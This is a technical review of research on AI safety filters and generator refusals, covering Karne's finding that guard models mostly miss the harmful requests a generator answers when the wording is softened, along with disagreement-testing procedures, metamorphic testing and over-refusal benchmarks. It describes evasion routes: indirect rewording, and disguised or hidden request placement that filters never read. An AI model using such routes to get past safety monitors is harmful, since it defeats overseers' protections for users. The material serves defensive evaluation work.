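In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, Karne (2026) measured how a real filter's misses divide between requests the generator refuses and requests it answers, which the tables don't show. Karne used 647 harmful requests from three public benchmarks: Aegis 2.0, HarmBench and StrongREJECT.

Each request has three versions that ask for the same thing. The indirect version implies its aim, the direct version states it plainly, and the blunt version spells it out without softening. Karne kept each original request as the version it matched and had a language model write the other two. Only 14 of the originals were indirect, so the model wrote nearly all the indirect requests.

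The comparison is valid only if the three versions of a request differ in wording but not in intent. Two language models checked this for every request, and two people checked a sample of 100. The two people judged that all three versions made the same request in 97% and 100% of cases, and identified the indirect version as the least explicit in 88% and 83%. They had much more trouble telling direct from blunt, and ranked all three versions in the intended order only 38% and 33% of the time, compared with 17% by chance. The contrast between indirect requests and the rest is therefore more reliable than the contrast between direct and blunt ones.

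The generator was Gemma-4-31B-IT, an open model from Google. Karne sampled eight replies to each version and had another language model label every reply as complying, refusing or deflecting (engaging with the topic without giving usable help). A request counted as answered if at least one of the eight replies complied. Gemma answered 12 of the 647 blunt requests, 71 of the direct ones and 340 of the indirect ones. It refused or deflected the blunt version of 344 requests every time but answered a softer version.

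Karne had the answers graded against the original request instead of the softened wording, to test whether the indirect requests were simply milder ones that the model was right to answer. Two automated graders both found at least one harmful answer for 297 of the 344 requests, or 86%. Two people also read 200 of the answers and judged whether each gave the user what the original request asked for in a usable form. One said yes for all 198 answers they rated, and the other for 194 of 200. Their ratings are good evidence that the model was helping with the original request, but they don't measure how dangerous the help was.

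### Recall on answered and refused requests

Karne ran seven filters on every version. Four use only the text of the request: Llama Guard 3, WildGuard, Qwen3Guard and gpt-oss-safeguard, which reasons about a written policy before answering. The other three use the generator's activations. Two are probes, small classifiers that Karne trained on the activations, and the third is Latent Guard, a score that Zhao and colleagues built to measure harmfulness inside a model. Karne set each filter's threshold so that the filter flagged 1% of 10,000 ordinary prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT.

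Filters are normally judged by their recall on all harmful requests together. Karne instead calculated recall separately for the requests that Gemma refused and those that it answered, then divided the first figure by the second. A ratio of 1 would mean that the filter did equally well on both. These are the results for the indirect versions, with the number of the 344 requests above that each filter let through in a version that Gemma answered:

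| Filter | Recall on refused requests | Recall on answered requests | Ratio | Let through, of 344 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 26% | 4% | 6.4 | 321 |
| Linear probe | 67% | 21% | 3.2 | 270 |
| Attention probe | 71% | 22% | 3.2 | 259 |
| Latent Guard | 66% | 24% | 2.8 | 261 |
| Qwen3Guard | 55% | 26% | 2.1 | 245 |
| WildGuard | 63% | 47% | 1.4 | 177 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 63% | 55% | 1.1 | 153 |

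The ratios range from 1.1 to 6.4, so every filter did worse on the requests that Gemma answered. The evidence is weakest for gpt-oss-safeguard. Its ratio has a 95% confidence interval of 1.0 to 1.3, and its scores cluster so closely near the threshold that 17% to 25% of its verdicts changed between runs. Karne took a majority vote over three runs to reduce this variation. On the direct versions, however, gpt-oss-safeguard's ratio was 2.0, so it has the same problem as the other filters.

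None of this is obvious from the usual summary statistic, AUROC, which is the probability that a random harmful request scores higher than a random harmless one. WildGuard missed almost half of the indirect versions at its threshold, even though its AUROC on them was 0.96. AUROC measures how well a filter ranks requests over all possible thresholds, and it doesn't distinguish requests the generator would answer from those it would refuse.

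Filters look better when tested on blunt requests than on indirect ones. Llama Guard 3 flagged 94% of the blunt requests and 15% of the indirect versions; Qwen3Guard flagged 99% and 40%. Gemma also refused 635 of the 647 blunt requests, so in a differential test on blunt requests alone, these filters and Gemma would agree almost everywhere, and nearly always correctly. That agreement would be little evidence of how they handle the same requests in softer language.

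Lowering the threshold catches more requests but also blocks more ordinary prompts. When Karne let WildGuard flag 10% of ordinary prompts instead of 1%, the number of requests it let through fell from 177 to 39 of the 344. Across thresholds that flagged from 0.1% to 10% of ordinary prompts, every filter still caught a larger share of refused requests than of answered ones. Combining filters brought little improvement at the same false-positive rate.

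The choice of ordinary prompts matters too. Karne also calibrated the filters on conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M, another collection, whose prompts they flagged more often. Limiting WildGuard to flagging 1% of those prompts required a stricter threshold, and it then let through 258 of the 344 requests.

The gap might reflect severity instead of wording, because the answered and refused requests within one level are different requests. If Gemma answered the milder ones and the filters caught the more serious ones, the ratios would exceed 1 even if directness had no effect. Karne divided the indirect requests into eight categories of harm, and the ratio pooled over the four text filters was above 1 in every category, from 1.13 to 1.88. For individual filters, it fell below 1 in four of the 32 combinations of filter and category. Severity is therefore less likely to be the whole explanation,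 but requests within a category such as fraud can still differ considerably in severity.

Karne concludes that catching a request adds nothing if the generator would have refused it anyway, and that the only misses that matter are on requests it would answer. This is true of a fixed pair of systems but not in general, because a company may replace its generator while keeping the filter, or the generator may answer on the ninth attempt after refusing eight times. A catch that was redundant in the test could then be the only thing stopping a leak.

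### WildGuard's misses, cell by cell

WildGuard's results for the indirect requests can be turned back into approximate counts. Gemma refused 307 requests (a figure that includes those it only deflected) and answered 340. WildGuard's recall was 0.63 on the refused requests and 0.47 on the answered ones, so it flagged about 0.63 × 307 = 193 and 0.47 × 340 = 160. Subtraction gives the misses:

| WildGuard | Gemma refused | Gemma answered | Total |
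|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 193 | 160 | 353 |
| Missed | 114 | 180 | 294 |
| Total | 307 | 340 | 647 |

These counts are calculated from rounded rates. Karne's separate rates for the three benchmarks imply 158 flagged and 182 missed among the answered requests, so these counts are probably off by about two.

Comparing WildGuard's flags with Gemma's refusals would produce 274 disagreements. In 160 of them, WildGuard correctly flagged a request that Gemma answered. In the other 114, WildGuard missed a request that Gemma refused. The test would therefore expose 114 of WildGuard's 294 misses (39%). It would discard the agreements, which consist of 193 requests that both systems caught and 180 (48%) that both missed.

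If the tester treated Gemma's refusals as the correct labels, the 160 correct flags would count as false positives, and the 180 leaks would count as harmless requests that WildGuard had rightly passed.

Now suppose that the tester used output judgements and that every answer was harmful, which slightly exaggerates what the graders found. There would be 373 disagreements, made up of all 180 leaks and 193 requests that both WildGuard and Gemma had caught. The 114 requests that WildGuard had missed but Gemma had refused would become agreements, so the tester would no longer see them.

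A formula from Mishra and colleagues shows what the disagreements in the refusal table do measure. Let π be the share of harmful requests that the generator refuses, h_ref the filter's recall on those requests, and h_ans its recall on the ones that the generator answers. The filter's overall recall minus the generator's refusal rate is

Δ = −π(1 − h_ref) + (1 − π)h_ans

The first term counts the requests that only the filter stopped, and the second counts those that only the generator stopped. For WildGuard and Gemma, this gives (160 − 114)/647, or about 7 percentage points in the filter's favour. The numerator leaves out the 180 leaks. Adding another thousand harmful requests that both systems let through would leave the 160 and 114 disagreements unchanged, but the filter's recall would drop from 55% to 21%.

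Mishra and colleagues applied the formula to 1,712 harmful prompts, most of them reworded to seem more innocent. They first set each filter's threshold so that it flagged as many harmless prompts as the generator refused. Across 15 generators, Llama Guard 3 caught a median of 39.5% of the harmful prompts, compared with 32.1% for the generators' own refusals. It caught refused prompts 4.2 times as often as answered ones, which supports Karne's finding on other prompts and models. However, these experiments used a phrase list to detect refusals, and the audit suggests that most of the "answered" prompts didn't lead to harmful help. Llama Guard 3's low recall on them is therefore weaker evidence of leaks than Karne's results, which come from a judge that read the replies and didn't count deflections as answers.

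### Why the filter and the generator miss the same requests

Karne attributes the shared errors to both systems treating blunt wording as a sign of harm. Softening a request makes the generator more likely to answer it and the filter less likely to flag it, so their errors coincide even if they share no components.

Part of the evidence comes from Gemma's activations. Karne scored how harmful each request appeared in them, using the same kind of comparison between harmful and harmless examples as the internal judgement. Scores are in standard deviations above the average for ordinary prompts. The indirect requests that Gemma refused averaged +3.1, and those it answered averaged +1.2. For the 344 requests that Gemma answered only in softer wording, the score averaged 3.8 lower for the softest version it answered than for the blunt version. A similar score from inside Qwen3Guard, which has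 no access to Gemma's activations, fell by 2.1 standard deviations for the same requests.

These measurements show that the scores change with wording, but not that wording determines the filter's verdict. To test this, Karne changed Qwen3Guard's activations without changing the text. Karne used half the requests to calculate the average difference between the activations for blunt and indirect versions of the same request, then added that difference to the activations for the other half. Qwen3Guard normally flagged 26% of the indirect requests that Gemma answered. It flagged 91% with half of the average difference added and 100% with all of it. Random changes of the same size left the figure at 26% to 28%.

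Qwen3Guard evidently responds to bluntness itself to a large extent. To test whether the change was only adding a clearer signal of harm, Karne removed the part of it that lay along the filter's measured harm direction. Adding half of the average difference then raised the flag rate to 57%, and adding all of it raised the rate to 85%. A direction that Karne derived from harmless prompts at the same three levels of bluntness raised the rate further, to 70% and 96%. But removing one direction doesn't guarantee that no information about harm remains, and Karne tested only one filter. Karne describes the result as consistent with the bluntness explanation, not as proof of it.

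Mishra and colleagues provide some independent support. They used Llama Guard 3's scores to predict whether each generator would refuse a prompt, controlling for whether the prompt was harmful and what share of the other generators had refused it. A score one standard deviation higher was still associated with about 1.9 times the odds of refusal (e^0.64). Llama Guard 3 has no access to the generators, so its scores must reflect something in the text that also affects their refusals.

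Some filters that read a generator's activations miss the same requests as the generator for a more direct reason. Zhao and colleagues found, and Mishra and colleagues confirmed on more models, that activations at the end of the whole prompt largely reflect whether the generator is about to refuse. A filter that reads them will tend to miss the requests that the generator is about to answer, however they are worded, so using it in a differential test comes close to comparing the generator with itself. Activations at the end of the user's request depend much less on the coming refusal, and Mishra and colleagues think Karne's explanation fits there.

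Karne's results cover only single requests in English, sent to Gemma without a system prompt (a developer's standing instructions) and with step-by-step reasoning switched off. The set also excludes 29 requests, mostly about biology, that the language model refused to rewrite, so it may underrepresent some of the most dangerous subjects. At the blunt level, recall on answered requests is based on only 12 cases. Karne did find the same general pattern with a second generator, Qwen3-32B.

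### Over-blocking and over-refusal

All 647 of Karne's requests are harmful, so the filter was right whenever it flagged a request that Gemma answered. In ordinary use, most such disagreements will be false positives unless harmful requests are common. A filter with a false-positive rate of 1% flags about 100 of every 10,000 harmless prompts, and a generator would normally answer most of those.

Over-refusal is the generator's equivalent. *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) defines it as refusing to give a helpful response when a safe and plausible answer is possible. In the refusal table, it appears as a disagreement in which the filter passes the request and the generator refuses it. Harmful requests that the filter missed and the generator refused fall in the same cell, so the tester can't tell the two apart without finding out whether the request was harmful.

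Researchers often test for both errors with harmless requests that look dangerous. *XSTest* (2023) contains 250 hand-written requests of this kind and 200 unsafe prompts that differ from safe ones by as few words as possible. One safe prompt is about killing a Python process (stopping a running program), and its unsafe partner is about killing a person. The unsafe prompts prevent a model that answers everything from getting a perfect score.

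At the thresholds Karne used, the four text filters flagged few of the safe XSTest prompts, which sound alarming but are harmless. Qwen3Guard flagged 0.4%, Llama Guard 3 flagged 1.6% and gpt-oss-safeguard flagged 4.0%. WildGuard flagged none, but it also missed almost half of the indirect harmful prompts. A filter can do well on XSTest simply because its threshold is strict. When Karne relaxed Qwen3Guard's threshold so that it flagged 10% of ordinary prompts instead of 1%, it flagged 11.2% of the safe XSTest prompts, but the share of leaks fell from 78% to 31% in a sample of 88 requests that Gemma answered only in softer wording.

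Filters with other thresholds over-block more. *PGuard* (2026) reports average over-blocking rates on XSTest and OR-Bench prompts of about 6% for one version of its filter, 14% to 15% for the other versions and 22% for a competitor, SIREN. On ordinary harmless text, the PGuard versions blocked only 3.7% to 5.1% of requests. Similarly, *When LLM Defenses Backfire* (2026), a comparison of methods for protecting language models, consistently found more over-refusal on XSTest than on safe questions from real users. Hard cases are useful for finding errors, but they exaggerate how often ordinary users encounter them.

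To find hard cases, Cui and colleagues had a language model write harmful prompts and rewrite them as harmless ones, then kept the 80,000 that a majority of three other models judged safe. From these they selected about 1,000 that several leading models had refused. A generator resembling those models will refuse many of the 1,000 because the prompts were chosen for being refused, so it should be expected to disagree often with a filter. Some of the refusals may be right. Cui and colleagues estimate that up to 1.8% of the prompts that pass their safety check are harmful, and the share is probably higher among prompts that several models refuse.

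Generators that refuse more harmful prompts also tend to refuse more harmless ones. Across 32 models from 2024 and earlier, Cui and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.89 between the two tendencies, where 1 would mean that the models ranked in the same order on both. A more cautious generator refuses some harmful prompts that a less cautious one would answer, so when the filter misses those prompts, a refusal-based test records disagreements instead of agreements. The tester also has to sort through more harmless requests that only the generator refused.

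*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) counts any harmless prompt that goes unanswered as a false refusal, because it makes no difference to a user whether the filter or the generator was responsible. On 100 harmless prompts matched to harmful ones, the generator alone refused 8, and 26 went unanswered with a guard model added. If the generator refused the same 8 each time, the guard over-blocked 18 prompts that the generator would have answered. Loosening the guard's threshold could then recover at most those 18 answers, because the generator would still refuse the other 8. The guard may also have blocked some of those 8, but the total doesn't show how many.

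## How to set up and run a disagreement test

A disagreement test needs two verdicts on every input, one from the filter and one from the generator, and neither may influence the other. The procedure below uses refusals as the generator's judgement. It also labels every answer as harmless or harmful, to catch cases where the filter and the generator both allow an input but the answer is harmful.

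```
policy    = written rules, fixed before the test starts
inputs    = prompts from several sources, without exact copies
threshold = the deployed value, or the score that flags 1%
            of a separate set of harmless prompts

for each x in inputs:
    s = filter_score(x)       # reads what the deployed filter reads
    F = "not allowed" if s >= threshold, else "allowed"

    repeat 5 times:
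        reply = generator(x)  # called directly, filter switched off
        label = refusal, harmless answer or harmful answer

    p = share of the 5 replies that are refusals
    G = "not allowed" if p > 0.5, else "allowed"
    save x, its source, s, F, p, G, all replies and all labels

cases  = every x where F and G differ, plus
         every x where F is "allowed" and any reply is harmful
groups = cases sorted into sets of near-duplicates
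send cases from every group to human review
```

### One batch, step by step

Suppose a company has built an input filter for questions about medicines and poisons, and a tester has to check it with 1,000 inputs before release.

The tester starts with the written policy, which forbids requests for help in harming people or animals with a drug or poison. Its six headings include overdose and illegal supply, and it explicitly allows questions about treatment, safe doses and history. The policy must not change once the test begins, because anyone who can reword it after seeing the results can make the filter right in most disagreements.

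*Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar starting point for testing generators. Its method uses the safety claims in a model's documentation to decide which prompts count as tests and whether to look for refusals. Refusals are a reasonable comparison for the company's six headings, but not for requests for a diagnosis, which the generator might decline only because it can't examine the patient.

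Of the 1,000 inputs, 500 are a random sample of ordinary traffic. Staff collected another 300, with 50 for each heading of the policy. The remaining 200 are 100 pairs, each with a harmless prompt and a harmful one in similar wording. In one pair, the harmless prompt asks how to keep a dog away from rat poison and the harmful one asks how to get a dog to eat it.

The new filter has no threshold yet. The company is willing to block 1% of harmless requests, so the tester runs the filter on 2,000 other prompts that a person has confirmed are harmless, and sets the threshold at the 20th-highest score, 0.62. If the filter were already in service, the tester would keep its existing threshold, since changing it would mean testing a filter that nobody uses. A new threshold must not come from the test inputs, or the tester could pick whatever value happens to suit those inputs. *Knowing When to Escalate*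 (2026), a study of which posts a moderation system should pass to people, also chose its thresholds on held-out data and fixed them before the evaluation.

The tester then sends all 1,000 inputs to the filter. Six calls time out, and the tester repeats them instead of recording them as passes. The tester also sends each input to the generator in a new conversation, with the filter switched off and using the finished product's system prompt. If the company rents its generator from another developer, that developer may run its own filter, which the tester can't switch off. The tester should record that filter's blocks separately wherever the interface reveals them.

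The generator replies to each input five times, because its judgement can change from one reply to the next. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, gave four open models 876 harmful prompts under 20 combinations of temperature and random seed. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the prompts received different labels in different runs. For Llama 3.1 8B, a single reply matched the verdict from repeated sampling 98.7% of the time at temperature zero but only 90.3% at temperature 1. Larsen recommends one reply at temperature zero, three at low temperatures and more at high ones.

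Those figures somewhat overstate how often a generator switches between refusing and answering, because they also include changes from refusal to partial help, and the model that assigned the labels was not fully consistent. Repeating each request still helps. If the generator refuses a request 30% of the time, taking the majority of five replies lowers the chance that two testers record different labels from 42% to 27%.

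In the company's test, the verdicts come out like this:

| | Generator refuses | Generator answers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter flags | 90 | 50 | 140 |
| Filter passes | 60 | 800 | 860 |
| Total | 150 | 850 | 1,000 |

The filter and the generator disagree on 110 inputs. In 27 of them, the filter's score is within 0.05 of the threshold, so a small change to the threshold would reverse the filter's label. But one prompt scores only 0.04, although the generator refused it all five times. A threshold low enough to catch that prompt would also flag a lot of harmless traffic. The tester can tell these cases apart only by saving the scores as well as the labels.

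Researchers seldom publish such records, but *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) provides verdicts and confidence scores for six general-purpose models and four dedicated filters on the same items. Anyone can use these to look for disagreements between the filters and the general-purpose models' stated judgements without running either. The direction of the errors varied greatly, with one model flagging 85% of harmless content and another missing 54% of harmful content.

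The grader also finds at least one harmful answer to 9 of the 800 inputs that the filter passed and the generator usually answered. Adding these possible leaks to the 110 disagreements makes 119 cases. Many are near-duplicates. For example, 14 are rewordings of one question about the maximum dose of a painkiller, which the filter flagged and the generator answered every time. The tester groups the near-duplicates, which leaves 70 groups, and the reviewers can begin with one case from each.

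The company's tester should group prompts by meaning but keep the two halves of each matched pair in separate groups. Larsen removed near-duplicates before testing by comparing the prompts' characters, with a similarity limit of 0.9. This catches small edits but misses rewordings. It could also merge the two halves of a matched pair, which may differ by only a few characters but need opposite verdicts.

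### Why logs of the live system are not enough

A log of users' requests, kept after the filter is released, can't show whether the generator would have answered a blocked request, because blocked requests never reach the generator. Looking for disagreements in the log would therefore miss these cases, though it would take less work than a separate test.

If the same 1,000 inputs had gone through the live system, the log would have no generator judgement for any of the 140 that the filter flagged. It would show the 60 disagreements in which the filter passed a request and the generator refused, but not the 50 in which the filter may have over-blocked. A filter that blocked everything would produce a log with no disagreements. Counting the 140 blocked requests as refusals by the generator would hide the gap by making the filter and generator appear to agree on all of them. The company could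 fill the gap by sending a sample of blocked requests to the generator without showing users the replies.

A log can at least show whether the filter or the generator stopped each request. Zhang, Guan and colleagues used this distinction in *0%, 45%, or 99%* (August 2026) to measure what share of a protected system's refusals came from its filter. Whenever their filter blocked a prompt, it returned a fixed sentence in place of the generator's reply. They counted exact matches with that sentence as blocks, B, and had a language model count the generator's own refusals, R, among the other replies. No prompt could fall into both counts, so the filter's share of the refusals was B/(B + R). The match had to be exact because generators often refuse in similar words, and a looser rule would have counted some of those refusals as blocks.

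The filter was WildGuard, which stood in front of two open models. The harmful requests were in disguised form, and the team ran 100 prompts for each combination of model and disguise. They varied only what WildGuard had to read:

| What WildGuard read | Blocks by the filter | Refusals by the generator | Filter's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| No part of the request | 0 | All refusals | 0% |
| The disguised request, as sent | 28–30 | 34–44 | 41–45% |
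| The original request behind the disguise | 98 | About 1 | 99% |

The 0% result comes from putting the request in a part of the input that WildGuard does not receive. The 99% result could not occur in a real system, since a disguise would be pointless if the filter could read the original.

When WildGuard read the original requests, the generators' refusals fell to about one in 100 because the filter had already blocked nearly everything, not because the generators became less cautious. The share therefore shows which system acted first, not which one was necessary. Zhang and colleagues make the same distinction, and they also ran the generators without a filter to measure what it added. When WildGuard read the disguised requests as sent, it blocked 28 to 30 prompts per 100, but the number that produced a harmful reply fell by only 9 to 20, presumably because many of the blocked requests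 would have failed anyway. When it read the originals, the apparent reduction was 38 to 59 per 100.

### Giving the filter the right text

Given these results, the filter in any test of this kind must receive exactly the input that the deployed filter would receive. If the deployed filter receives only the user's latest message, the test filter should not receive the whole conversation. If the deployed filter receives shortened versions of long documents, the test filter should too.

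The rule is easy to break by accident, because a test record may contain both the researcher's original request and the text that the system actually received. Zhang and colleagues read the code of four other testing tools and a widely used benchmark, and found that the benchmark stores the two versions side by side without marking which is which. Apart from the effect they measured themselves, they found no published result that had been inflated by confusing the two versions, so the mistake is a known risk but is not known to be widespread. The remedy is to store the versions under clearly different names and let the filter's code read only the version sent.

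A test also needs harmless inputs in every format that it uses for harmful ones. Two filters blocked 100 and 81 of 100 undisguised harmful requests, but blocked none when the same requests were in the part of the input that the filters don't receive. They also passed all 200 harmless prompts in that format. The filters gave the same answer to all 300 inputs because they had received none of the content. If the test had used only harmful prompts, this would have looked like very poor accuracy.

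Counting only total refusals would have hidden this. With one generator, 91 of 100 harmful requests were still refused when the filter could not read them, and all 100 were refused when a different filter read the whole input. By that count the two systems look almost equally safe, although the first filter blocked none of the requests and the second blocked 99.

### Where to get the inputs

Suppose that 10 of the company's 110 disagreements come from a random sample of 500 prompts from ordinary traffic, 62 from the 300 prompts collected by policy heading, and 38 from the 100 matched pairs. The overall rate of 11% applies only to this mixture of prompts. The random sample has a rate of 2%, and it is the only part that resembles what users send. It is also the least efficient way to find disagreements, because the tester had to run 50 prompts to find each one, and a rare kind of harm might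 not appear at all.

Sampling by policy category guarantees that the sample includes rare subjects, and it can expose a weakness that an average would hide. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) compared the general-purpose model Llama 4 with Llama Guard, the filter from the same family, on posts from the social network Bluesky. Both received Bluesky's written policy. Llama Guard often passed targeted insults and profanities that Llama 4 correctly labelled as rude, and it also passed many posts that Llama 4 labelled as nudity. Since both models had the same definitions, a difference in policy can't explain the disagreements. Llama Guard may recognise insults but have trouble applying a policy that differs from the one in its training.

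The generator's judgement is also steadier in some categories than in others. In Larsen's data, 89.3% of copyright-related prompts were unstable (fewer than 16 of 20 replies had the same label), but none of the 15 self-harm prompts were. Testers therefore need more replies per prompt to get reliable verdicts on copyright than on self-harm.

Matched pairs show whether the filter responds to meaning or just to alarming words. If it flags both rat-poison prompts or passes both, it has misclassified one of them, whatever the generator does. However, someone has to write each pair and judge correctly that one half is harmful and the other isn't, so pairs take a lot of work to produce and reflect their writers' ideas of what might confuse a filter.

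When a company has millions of unlabelled prompts, it can run both systems on all of them and review only the largest disagreements. *Minimizing Manual Annotation Cost In Supervised Training From Corpora* (1996) includes a similar procedure, which sends an example to a human annotator whenever two models classify it differently.

In *I Am Going MAD*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2020) ran 11 image classifiers on 168,000 unlabelled photographs. For each pair of classifiers, they kept the photographs on which both were at least 80% confident, ranked them by how far apart the two labels were in meaning, and had people check only the top k. A disagreement between "chihuahua" and "watermelon" therefore ranked above one between two breeds of dog. With m classifiers, people check at most m(m − 1)k/2 photographs, however large the collection is. Two of the classifiers had nearly identical accuracy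 on a standard test set, but the selected photographs revealed a difference between them. The method ranks classifiers against each other but doesn't estimate how often any of them is wrong.

For a filter and a generator, a simple measure of the gap is |s − p|, where s is the filter's score and p is the share of refusals. The prompt that scored 0.04 and was refused all five times has a gap of 0.96, so it would rank near the top of a list sorted by gap. But the two numbers are not on the same scale, as the company's threshold of 0.62 suggests. Scores can differ in meaning even between models doing the same task. Hu found that all six general-purpose models were overconfident, to different degrees. The tester can reduce the problem by replacing each filter score with its rank among all the filter scores.

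A more serious problem is that the largest gaps may come from refusals unrelated to the filter's policy. In a test of a violence filter, if the generator refuses a request for a petition because it is political, that request would go to the top of the list even though the filter made no error. The tester should remove such subjects before ranking.

### Searching for disagreements

Instead of ranking existing inputs, a program can change an input until two systems disagree about it. Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *DeepXplore*, did this for neural networks that recognised images, steered cars or detected malicious software. DeepXplore starts with an unlabelled input x that all the networks put in the same class, c. It picks one network, j, at random and tries to increase

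obj₁(x) = Σₖ≠ⱼ Fₖ(x)[c] − λ₁ · Fⱼ(x)[c]

where Fₖ(x)[c] is the probability that network k gives to class c, and λ₁ controls how much weight the search puts on changing network j's answer. The sum rewards the other networks for keeping their original answer, and the subtracted term rewards network j for abandoning it.

Suppose three networks give a photograph probabilities of 0.90, 0.85 and 0.80 of showing a car, and DeepXplore picks the third. With λ₁ = 1, the objective is 0.90 + 0.85 − 0.80 = 0.95. If a slightly darker photograph gets 0.88, 0.80 and 0.30, the objective rises to 1.38, and the third network will probably have changed its answer. DeepXplore finds such changes by calculating how the objective changes with each part of the input and then taking small steps that increase it, under constraints that keep the input realistic. In one case, darkening a picture of a road made a steering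 network turn right, into a guardrail, when it should have turned left.

Pei and colleagues point out that a search like this can find many differences with the same cause by making tiny changes to one successful input, so the number of differences is a poor measure of a test. They therefore added a second term, λ₂ · fₙ(x), which rewards the search for activating a neuron, n, that no earlier test had activated. In one experiment on handwritten digits, this term reduced the number of differences from 871 to 776 but increased the average size of the changes to the images, the team's measure of variety, by about 19%.

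DeepXplore needs networks with the same function, because otherwise a difference between them doesn't imply a mistake. It compared three networks at a time, all trained for one task, such as reading digits. A filter and a generator have different tasks, so a search that rewarded every difference between them would tend to find harmless ones, such as refusals for reasons outside the filter's policy. DeepXplore also can't find a mistake that all the networks make, as Pei and colleagues acknowledged. They thought such mistakes unlikely because developers usually build networks independently, but Karne's results show that filters and generators often miss the same requests.

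*Disagreement-Guided Agentic Data Curation for Multimodal Safety* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids the mismatch by giving every judge the same written policy. One model proposes situations close to the policy's boundary, and another turns them into pictures, such as one of puppies for sale in the compartments of a vending machine in a cheerful shopping centre. The classifier under test and three separate calls to a rater model then judge each picture independently. If the three calls agree with one another but not with the classifier, the classifier may be wrong. If they disagree among themselves, the picture goes to further review, because the policy itself may be unclear.

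The search gives a reward of 1.0 when the raters are split, 0.7 when they disagree with the classifier, and nothing for agreement. A memory of earlier attempts helps it avoid repetition. Three-quarters of its proposals explore new situations, and the rest vary previously rewarded ones. In trial runs of about 120 attempts, the search found 19 or 20 difficult pictures with settings that favoured new situations, and 14 or 15 with settings that favoured variations.

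It is less certain that these pictures are also difficult for people. Two trained experts disagreed about 24 of 100 pictures from the search and 17 of 100 from a comparison set, a difference that could be due to chance. The three raters also come from one model family, so a mistake they share would look like a classifier error. In a filter test, the generator could replace the raters if it stated its judgement under the filter's policy. Whatever judges the tester uses, inputs from a search over-represent the kinds of failure that the search rewards.

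### Inputs with a known verdict

The tester doesn't need the generator's judgement on an input whose correct verdict is already known. Metamorphic testing can provide such inputs if someone starts with a text that is certainly harmful and changes it without removing the harm. A filter that passes the new version has made an error, even if the generator would have answered it too. These tests can therefore expose filter errors that a comparison with the generator's refusals discards.

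In *MTTM*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2023) built a tool of this kind for text moderation. To make the changes realistic, they had three annotators read 2,000 messages from online platforms. The annotators judged 1,476 toxic and thought the writers had deliberately altered 121 to get past moderation. From these, the team derived 11 kinds of change that leave the meaning clear to a human reader, and applied them to abuse, malicious advertising and pornography in English and Chinese. Google's commercial product missed up to 83.9% of the resulting texts, Baidu's up to 51% and Huawei's up to 82.5%.

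Much of the same team extended the approach to pictures and video in *Validating Multimedia Content Moderation Software via Semantic Fusion* (2023). Their tool, DUO, combines material from different media into one item that is toxic by construction. They tested five commercial products and two research models, and some of the products missed every item in a test category. Both tools use changes that seemed likely to defeat moderation, so the rates reflect the products' weak points in the early 2020s, not their performance on ordinary content.

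The expected verdict is correct only if the text is still harmful after the change. Wang and colleagues cite an earlier finding that 44% of the cases from leading tools for testing language software were false alarms, because the new text had a different meaning or broken grammar. People should therefore check a sample of the generated inputs before anyone counts the filter's errors. MTTM and DUO begin with toxic material, so they can't reveal over-blocking. To find false positives, a tester has to build harmless inputs in the same way.

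Later work applies the idea to the filters around language models. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) gave such filters paraphrases and found that their scores varied significantly and their labels often changed. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025) added retrieved documents to the text that a filter reads and measured the flip rate, the share of inputs whose label changed. A flip may correct an error or introduce one, and telling which requires knowing the correct label.

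Testers have many relations to choose from. *From Untestable to Testable* (2026) reports a review of 1,024 papers that found 191 relations for language tasks. The researchers implemented 36 of them and ran about 560,000 tests on three language models, with results the paper describes as mixed. It also notes that a failed test in ordinary software points to a particular piece of code, while the cause of a language model's failure may lie in its training data or in billions of parameters. A tester who has found a real error may therefore still not know what to repair.

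## Deciding which side of a disagreement is wrong

Herbold and Tunkel (2022), in *Differential testing for machine learning*, applied the method to classifiers that should have been much easier to compare than a filter and a generator. They took standard classification algorithms from four software libraries, each in a different programming language, and used the documentation to give matching versions the same settings. They trained each pair on the same data and compared the predicted classes. In 457 of 696 comparisons (65.6%), the two versions disagreed about at least one item.

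Most of these differences were small. Only 67 comparisons (9.6%) showed a statistically significant difference in classes, and chance alone would produce about 5%. Even so, Herbold and Tunkel could not identify the bugs. The linear support vector machine has an exact mathematical definition that should nearly always lead to the same answer, yet no two versions of it gave identical results.

They suspected four causes: vague descriptions of the algorithms in the literature, undocumented settings fixed in the code, optimisations for speed, memory or numerical stability, and differences between programming languages. To tell these apart, they would have had to audit the source code of all four libraries, which was beyond their resources. They concluded that people who know an implementation well could still use the method if they count only significant differences in the predicted classes. This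 would miss a bug that affects only a few items.

When a filter and a generator disagree, a tester has to find out why before blaming either, because some disagreements aren't caused by errors. The case for testing one against the other rests on the assumption that one of them must be wrong when they disagree. Herbold and Tunkel couldn't establish this even for programs that were supposed to implement the same algorithm, and there are more reasons why a filter and a generator might differ.

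### Six causes and a check for each

| Possible cause | Check | What is at fault if the answer is yes |
|---|---|---|
| Random variation | Does either verdict change when the tester repeats the input? | The unstable system |
| Different information | Does the disagreement disappear when both systems receive the same text and context? | What the operator gives the filter to read |
| Different thresholds | Does it disappear at another threshold that the operator could accept? | The filter's setting |
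| Different policy scope | Does it disappear when both systems apply the same written policy? | Neither system, unless the filter was meant to follow that policy |
| Weaker understanding | Does a faithful rewording change a verdict, or do both halves of a matched pair get the same one? | The system that misread the input |
| Unsettled policy | Do people who apply the policy independently also disagree? | The policy |

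The tester should work down the table, because the early checks take little effort and rule out explanations that would make the later results hard to interpret. For example, a generator's random refusals can look like errors caused by a rewording. More than one cause can also apply to the same input.

The tester repeats the input to check for random variation. Most test procedures already do this for the generator, but some filters' verdicts vary too, as Karne found with gpt-oss-safeguard. If a verdict keeps changing, the tester should record it as unstable and leave it out of the count of wrong verdicts.

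Filters often have less information than generators because they read less text. Suppose a user complains about a neighbour's dog and then asks, "How much chocolate would it take?" A filter that reads only the latest message passes it, while a generator that has the whole conversation refuses. If the filter flags the question once it receives the conversation, the filter works and the company is giving it too little text. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* notes the same problem on social networks, where a reply may be rude only in the context of its thread and a harmless-looking post may link to harmful material.

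### Thresholds and definitions of hate speech

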